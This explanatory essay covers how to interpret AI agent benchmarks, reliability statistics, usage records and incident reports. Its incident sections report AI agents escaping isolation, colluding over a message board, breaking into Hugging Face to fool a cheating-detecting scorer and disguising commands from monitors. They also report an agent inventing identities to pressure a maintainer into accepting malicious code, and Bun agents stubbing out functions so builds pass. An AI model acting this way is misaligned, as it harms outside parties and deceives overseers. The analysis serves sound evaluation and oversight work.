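Most people use agents for things other than programming. Koc and colleagues sorted more than 10 million requests to personal assistants into groups to find out what people ask for, then based 100 tasks on them. Each task comes with a realistic collection of files (a median of 188), which may include outdated notices and phishing emails. In November 2026 the researchers tested 12 models in up to five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort. They ran each task three times in each setup, for 53,100 runs in total. An AI judge marked 90 of the tasks, and an agent had to meet every requirement to pass.

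GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of its runs, but Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 1.1 points of it. Sol cost about a sixth as much per run.

A low pass rate can hide how often an agent got the main answer right. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but according to an email it has a private event that evening. Another has a free table, but at the more distant of its two branches. The agent chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts (98%), but only 152 attempts (29%) passed. In another 331, the agent failed only because it did not name the files that supported its choice. The user had asked for those names, so the failures were real, but they would not matter to someone who only wanted a good restaurant.

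A benchmark that checks only whether the work is correct can score agents too highly. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness requirement, 2,589 (9.9%) broke a safety requirement. In one task, the agent uses a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment. An agent that chooses the right time but mentions the entry in its reply to the clinic has disclosed private information.

### Three successes in a row

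Someone who uses an agent every day needs it to succeed repeatedly. If each run succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *k* successes in a row is *p*^*k*. Anthropic uses this formula to calculate that an agent that succeeds on 75% of tries has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³ ≈ 0.42).

ShellBench's identical runs make it possible to check this formula. The table compares its predictions for GPT-6 Astra, using *p* = 0.625, with what happened:

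| Result of three runs of one task | Formula | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | 24% | 48.8% |
| At least one succeeds | 95% | 75.1% |
| None succeeds | 5% | 24.9% |

Like the formula for pass@k, this one is inaccurate because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds half the time on the others. Its average success rate is 75%, but its chance of succeeding in all three attempts at a randomly chosen task is (1 + 0.5³)/2, or 56%. Any such variation makes both three successes and three failures more common than the formula predicts.

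Astra had mixed results in the remaining 26.3% of cases. For its average to be 62.5%, it must have succeeded twice in about 14.8% of cases and once in 11.5%. A second run of the same task therefore succeeds about 86% of the time after a success, but only about 23% of the time after a failure. This means a business with one recurring job can learn a lot from one attempt about whether the agent suits it.

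A person with varied errands doesn't have this advantage. If someone gives Astra three different tasks chosen at random, success on one is little help in predicting success on the next, so the simple formula is about right. Astra would complete all three only about 24% of the time.

Runs can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. A broken tool or a bad model update affects every run until someone fixes it, and in a long job an early mistake can spoil all the later steps. Scoring errors, by contrast, make an agent look less consistent than it is. When Koc and colleagues had the judge grade 40 unchanged answers repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

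### Two ways to score Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam tests agents on long professional tasks in 55 fields, from financial accounts to brain imaging. Two results from 2026 seem to show a large improvement in two months. In July, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported that agents could complete about one task in four. In September, OpenAI's launch announcement gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 59.3%.

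These figures use different scoring rules. One in four is a pass rate, the share of tasks an agent completes in full. It matches the 24.0% that Sun and colleagues reported for the best agent in their paper, GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI did not say which measure it had used, but the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* lists 59.3% as Astra's average score, which includes partial credit, and 34.2% as its pass rate.

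| Model, run in Codex | Pass rate | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 59.3% |

By either measure, the improvement from GPT-5.5 to Astra was between 7 and 12 points. A reader who compared the July figure with the September one would have put it at 35. (GPT-5.5's pass rate is slightly higher here than in the paper, perhaps because the leaderboard uses 147 tasks and the paper 152.)

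The pass rate is the better guide for a customer who needs finished work, while partial credit is more relevant to someone who can complete a good draft. The two measures differ widely even on the easiest group of tasks, where Astra's average score is 82.3% and its pass rate is 52.2%. On many tasks, however, an agent gets no partial credit if it fails a basic condition, for example that a machine tool must not collide with anything.

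Strong results on shorter tests did not carry over to these tasks. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, but its pass rate was 23.3% on the 105 tasks in Agents' Last Exam that agents can attempt from the command line. Sun and colleagues attributed about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often wrote their own scripts when a professional would have used specialist software.

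Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* uses a revised set of 122 tasks, and the same GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6% of them. The score of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also rose, from 28.3% to 35.2% in the same harness, so the revised set is probably easier for these models. The best agent on version 1.1 is now GPT-6.2 Astra, which completes 47.5% of the tasks in full.

### Freelance projects and expert comparisons

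The grading standard can matter as much as the realism of the tasks. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses real freelance projects and grades the results by whether a client would accept them. Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work* reports the first results, from October 2025. The best of six agents, from the startup Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. No agent earned more than $1,810 of a possible $143,991, or 1.3%, so the successful projects were evidently cheaper than average.

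In GDPval, experts instead compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer. In OpenAI's first results, from September 2025, experts rated just under half of the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's. A month later, agents performed very poorly on the Remote Labor Index.

Both results can be accurate. GDPval's tasks are mostly well specified and come with the files the model needs. Many of the freelance projects involve work such as game development, which requires several kinds of software and can produce an unacceptable result in many ways. Work can also win a comparison and still need corrections before a client would pay for it.

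Both results describe older agents. The pass rates on Agents' Last Exam show how much models have improved since then, but people still cite old figures. *DAYJOB*, published in October 2026, still gives 2.5% as the best result on the Remote Labor Index.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents complete tasks for their own staff. OpenAI released its first such report in September 2026 and an update in November. The update gives an October success rate of 46% on research tasks of two to four hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

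An average like this can change even if the agents' abilities stay the same. If staff gave agents equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the success rate would be 52%. If staff came to trust the agents more and gave them the harder kind three quarters of the time, the rate would fall to 38.5%.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Naam uses it in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to estimate that the company's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. In October, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

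### Do benchmarks exaggerate by a factor of 33 to 41?

Naam argues that benchmark-based estimates of task length are far above the real figures for agents at work. At 80% success, Naam puts the tasks that agents handle at 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, which works out to about 8.8 hours and 6.2 hours.

Naam extrapolated those estimates using a rule of thumb that METR's 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The longest horizon on the METR chart Naam shows is about 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. With that measured figure, the ratios would be 15 for OpenAI and 27 for Google. Newer models can presumably handle longer tasks, so the benchmark figure should be higher than 4 hours, but nobody knows by how much.

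Unclear or impossible tasks can account for a large part of the gap. The agent in the earlier example of METR's curve has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours. If 15% of the tasks it receives at work are impossible, whatever their length, it must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. It reaches that rate only on tasks of up to 39 minutes, so its 80% horizon falls by four fifths, though the agent is no less capable. Its 50% horizon falls by about a third, to about 10.6 hours.

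Naam increased OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for unclear tasks and broken tools, but does not describe a similar adjustment to Google's. It is hard to know how large this adjustment should be, and the 80% horizon is very sensitive to it.

Expert speed matters too. METR's task lengths are for a skilled person who is new to the project, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' estimates are for their own experienced staff, a 16-minute task at OpenAI could take one of METR's contractors well over two hours. The table shows how this would change the ratios:

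| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Naam's ratio | 33 | 41 |
| If company staff are three times as fast | 11 | 14 |
| If company staff are ten times as fast | 3.3 | 4.1 |

Even the largest correction, for a tenfold difference in speed, leaves a gap at 80% success. It might remove nearly all of the gap at 50%, where METR's horizon of about a working week is roughly 13 times OpenAI's three hours.

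The remaining gap is at least partly due to differences in the tasks. METR needs tasks that a program can mark, while OpenAI's researchers ask for whatever they need, often in code that only the company uses. This should lower the agent's success rate at work compared with METR's tests. But the researchers also have little reason to give an agent work they expect it to fail, which should raise its success rate. The published figures do not show which effect is stronger.

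Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly between June and October. The 50% figures suggest much faster growth. Between March and October, success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. On a curve like METR's, that means the horizon doubles every 2.7 to 4 months, depending on how steep the curve is. This is close to METR's own estimate of 3.6 months. The calculation assumes that the mix of tasks stayed the same, but it probably changed.

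Naam is right that readers shouldn't take a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can do unattended. But 33 and 41 are not reliable conversion factors, because they depend on the choice of an 80% success rate, an extrapolated benchmark figure, and whose working time each side counts.

### When a benchmark understates an agent

A benchmark can also understate how well an agent would perform at work. The setup may be poor, as when the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves. The tested model may also differ from the one customers use. Snorkel AI warns that Anthropic may have served a less capable variant of Claude Fable 5 during its evaluation, so the model's pass rate of 25.7% on Agents' Last Exam may be too low.

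Broken or overly strict tasks have the same effect. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains why they are common in software benchmarks. Programmers write tests to check one change, and a benchmark later uses those tests to judge every possible solution. The original programmers could also discuss the problem, but the agent usually gets only the written description.

Benchmarks that count only complete, unaided success also ignore an agent's contribution to work that a person finishes. On the hardest group of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6 Astra passed 10.5% but earned an average score of 27.4%. Some of the unfinished attempts might save a professional hours, while others would take longer to repair than to replace, and neither figure distinguishes between them. To tell them apart, Koc and colleagues suggest having independent reviewers record what they had to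 check or correct before they could use each piece of work.

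## Capabilities discovered outside planned tests

Everyday use can reveal abilities and faults that no planned test has shown, partly because a test may consist of a few hundred runs, while customers may run a popular agent millions of times. Customers also ask for things that no tester thought of.

### What 300 clean runs can rule out

Suppose a tester runs an agent 300 times and never sees it delete a file without permission. If the true rate of this behaviour is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no instance in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

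(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 runs the limit is 1%, so the tester can't rule out that the agent deletes files in one run in 100. The table shows how larger samples help, for a behaviour with a true rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Runs | Upper limit if the tester sees nothing | Chance of at least one instance | Expected instances |
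|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3% | 0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% | 0.3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | Nearly 100% | 100 |

A test of this size can also miss more common faults. The news site Forkast reports that OpenAI found misaligned behaviour in about 0.25% of real coding tasks with GPT-5.6. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would have a 47% chance of missing the behaviour, while a million tasks would contain about 2,500 instances.

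The formula can make a test look more informative than it is. If the 300 runs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the behaviour depends on the task, the effective sample is closer to 30 and the upper limit is about 10%. Running the same tasks more often would hardly lower that limit.

A larger test doesn't help if it leaves out the situation that causes the behaviour. Suppose the venue-booking agent sends a copy of the user's passport whenever a booking page includes a request for one, as one page in 10,000 does. If the tester didn't think to include passport requests, a million test bookings wouldn't reveal the fault. The first customer to reach such a page would discover it at once.

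### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Earlier tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, had given a partial warning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* reports that Sol could find software flaws and build parts of an attack, but could not complete an attack on a hardened target by itself. Sol also went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol completed 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once, but succeeded in only 28% of attempts on average.

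The public had no test results for the model that led the attack, an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve hidden text. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system and to reach the internet.

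Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that used the message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Tasks that looked impossible seem to have driven much of this activity. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

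The agents could already produce the expected answer to any task. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the automated scorer detected cheating, so that they could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so the attack did not raise their scores and left no sign in the benchmark results.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible:

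| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, but the leaders handling it are unaware of the message board |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
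| 19–20 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation, which traces the attack to OpenAI's agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |

Hugging Face recognised in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents was behind the attack, but could not identify the model. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) gave the first explanation of the agents' motive, which was that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. This explanation was incomplete. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra describes believing it too before joining the METR and Redwood investigation, and badly underestimating how many agents took part.

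The investigators corrected these errors by reading about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, which included the agents' private reasoning. But Cotra reports that in about 7% of them, an agent had disguised one command as another, so even the transcripts were not fully reliable. The investigators found fairly obvious cases but could not rule out better-hidden ones.

The attack happened during a planned test, but one designed to measure a different ability. Testers normally treat each run as a separate trial, whereas these agents shared discoveries and persuaded one another to continue. To show all this, a planned test would have needed many agents, very large budgets, tasks that might be impossible, and someone watching for cooperation. OpenAI has since built a test of how often models compromise infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold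 when the model runs with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions.

Better monitoring would have been simpler than another test. OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company was already using such monitors elsewhere, but not on these evaluations.

OpenAI concluded that abilities seen in simulated attacks also work against real systems, which is true for large groups of agents with huge budgets and few safeguards. The Hugging Face breach does not prove that the system card was wrong about Sol, since the prototype carried out most of it and Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target. Customers also can't learn much from the breach about how the finished product behaves.

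### Bun, rewritten in 11 days

People discover other abilities by attempting jobs that look too big. Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, and its command-line tool gets more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, in 11 days in May 2026. The work cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges developers. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

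Published tests gave little reason to expect the Bun rewrite to work, and Sumner did not expect it to either. Three engineers working for a year put in about 6,000 hours, while the longest task in METR's suite at the time took a person 30 hours. But the comparison is misleading, because METR leaves out long jobs that many people could divide up. Bun had 1,448 files to translate, and up to 64 copies of Claude worked on them at once. The rewrite is therefore better evidence of what a well-organised team of agents can do than of how long a single agent can stay on task.

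Sumner also did much of the organising. To prepare, Sumner discussed translation rules with Claude for about three hours and ran a trial on three files. For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. At first, the agents disrupted one another's work in the shared code repository. Later, some made the program compile by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, calls the project an "extremely sophisticated" piece of engineering with agents.

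Bun was also unusually easy to check. Its existing tests did not depend on the language Bun was written in, and they made more than a million checks on each main operating system. The new version passed all of them before Sumner adopted it, but the rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

Sumner described the project in July and disclosed that Anthropic owned Bun and had provided an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. Outsiders could verify part of his account. Willison found a Bun version number newer than any regular release in an installed copy of Claude Code, which supported Sumner's statement that Anthropic was already shipping the Rust version. Nobody can check in the same way the estimate that the job would have taken three engineers a year, because nobody did it by hand.

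A planned test could have revealed this ability, since the scoring was already automatic. But if each run cost as much as Sumner's, METR's usual six would come to about $1 million. The tester would also have to decide how much human guidance to allow. Without any, the agents might have failed at an early obstacle, and the result would have understated what a skilled user could achieve with them.

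### Rebuilding video games

Hobbyists have used AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. Such projects used to take volunteer teams years.

GPT-6 Astra's high score on SRE-Bench had already shown part of this ability. The hobbyists showed that agents could use similar skills on much larger programs that people cared about.

The ability to rebuild games would have been the easiest of the three discoveries to make in a planned test, because a program can compare the rebuilt game with the original. A testing company might still hesitate to use commercial games without the owners' permission, or to pay for many long attempts. Hobbyists can split the cost and each choose a favourite game. A finished game shows that an agent can rebuild it with a hobbyist's help, but not how many other attempts failed.

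### What developers learn from usage records

A developer can study records of how people use its products instead of waiting for users to publish their successes. Anthropic has published more of this research than most developers. The table compares two of its studies with a pilot that let outsiders study its data.

| Study | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) | Claude Code sessions, and 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers built on Claude | How those customers' actions fit together, and any human review outside the recorded exchange |
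| Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) | About 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 | Sessions without a person taking part, and what happened to the work afterwards |
| Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) | About 250,000 conversations for each of three outside teams | Business plans and agents built on Claude through its developer interface |

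The first study shows how much freedom people give agents. In Claude Code, the median uninterrupted stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026. It did not jump when Anthropic released new models, so Anthropic infers that models could already handle more independence than users allowed. That is plausible, but the measure also depends on who is using the product. It fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

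The records can also show where mistakes would matter. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It could not tell which of these were real, and believes many of the riskiest-looking ones came from security tests.

The June study comes closer to measuring success. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate or higher expertise. The same product can therefore look about twice as capable when the user understands the problem. But Claude judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a user who gives clear instructions and confirms when the work is done may score higher on both.

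A developer can use such records to learn what people attempt, when they step in and where they get stuck. The records are less useful for finding the most an agent can do, since few people try to push it to its limit. They also rarely show whether anyone used the finished work. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been unable to see Claude's effects outside user sessions, and introduces a survey of users to help fill that gap.

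To protect privacy, Anthropic's system automatically removes groups of similar activity that involve too few customers. A million records should contain about 100 instances of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 uses, but if all of them come from two customers, they will not appear in the published study. New abilities are likely to appear first among a few unusual users, so the filter removes evidence of them when it would be most surprising.

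Outsiders can't check these studies by reading the conversations. In Anthropic's pilot, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote their own questions, which Claude answered for every conversation. The researchers saw only the resulting categories and the share of conversations in each. They first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories with the pilot data. Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the original conversations. Imperial College London's audit covered the privacy of the data, not its accuracy.

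The sample was narrow too. According to Anthropic's appendix to the pilot, it included only people on individual plans, and the Claude Code sessions came only from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. A company that wants to know how agents handle refunds would learn little from the pilot. Still, the researchers could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic, which makes the pilot more credible than a study Anthropic designed and published alone.

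Outside organisations can also analyse their own records. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff spent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. Unlike the teams in the pilot, METR had the original transcripts, but seven people at an AI research organisation are not typical users.

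### Incident reports

An incident report can explain a single event in far more detail than usage statistics, but it often omits how many similar runs went well. AISI's *Incident Report*, about its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026, gives both the details and the number of runs. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total, gave them internet access and switched off some safety filters. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

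Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's observed rate was therefore 2.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07% to 15%. If the true rate were 2.9%, AISI would have had about a 36% chance of seeing no such incident in 35 runs with Sol.

Even that wide interval is valid only if the runs were independent, and some were not. One agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a setup mistake also led the agent to conclude that it could not finish the task without exceeding its scope. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would do the same.

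AISI found the problem because its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The test was not designed to detect it. AISI is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. The developers also depend on such discoveries. OpenAI learned on 3 August what Sol had done in an evaluation that began on 25 July.

The public learns of an incident only if someone notices it and publishes it, by choice or because the law requires it. The organisation involved also decides how much to include. Forlini points out that OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach left out the exact instructions the company had given the agents. Those instructions could help outsiders judge how much of the agents' behaviour came from the setup. The European Commission's planned investigations may reveal more, but incident reports will always be better evidence that something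 can happen than of how often it does.

### A survey of 157 companies

Customer surveys can reveal failures that never become public incidents. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports a survey of 157 enterprises. Half had released an agent or other language-model feature that passed their own tests and then caused a failure affecting customers. A quarter had seen this more than once. Only 5%, or about eight companies, fully trusted automated evaluation.

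These figures may not represent companies in general, because the respondents were self-selected. Companies that had a bad experience may have been more likely to respond. If they were twice as likely to respond as other companies, a true share of one third would appear in the survey as one half. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, but that margin doesn't account for who chose to answer.

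The survey also doesn't give a failure rate for agents, because a company that had one serious failure in a million requests counts the same as one whose only agent failed on its first day. But about 78 companies reported that an agent had passed their own tests and then failed customers, so the problem isn't confined to a few firms. Two thirds of the respondents nevertheless allow some changes to agents to go live after automated tests alone, or are working towards this.

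### How anecdotes mislead

Individual stories are even more selective. Suppose 100 people give an agent the same difficult job, and it succeeds 5% of the time. If only the users who succeed write about it, the public will see about five impressive results from an agent that nearly always fails. Bad news is selective too, because people are more likely to report a deleted database than a correctly booked room.

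People also tend to leave out the human help when they retell these stories. Sumner's account of Bun describes the planning, the false starts and the constant supervision, which are missing from a headline about an AI that rewrote half a million lines in 11 days. Someone who reads only the headline may expect the same result from a one-line request, though Sumner says plainly that the project did not work that way.

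It can also be unclear how much of a success is the agent's own work. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had to run code outside its restricted environment, and it succeeded. It got its first lead from a bug fix that the software's developers had added 55 minutes before the test began, and which the version under attack still lacked. A short account that left out the fix might imply that Sol did all the work itself. The result is strong evidence that an agent can quickly turn a published fix into an attack, but weaker evidence that it could have found the flaw unaided.

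A story that mentions only a new model can also make an ability look new when an older model already had it. According to Irregular, for example, GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe flaws that Sol found in testing.
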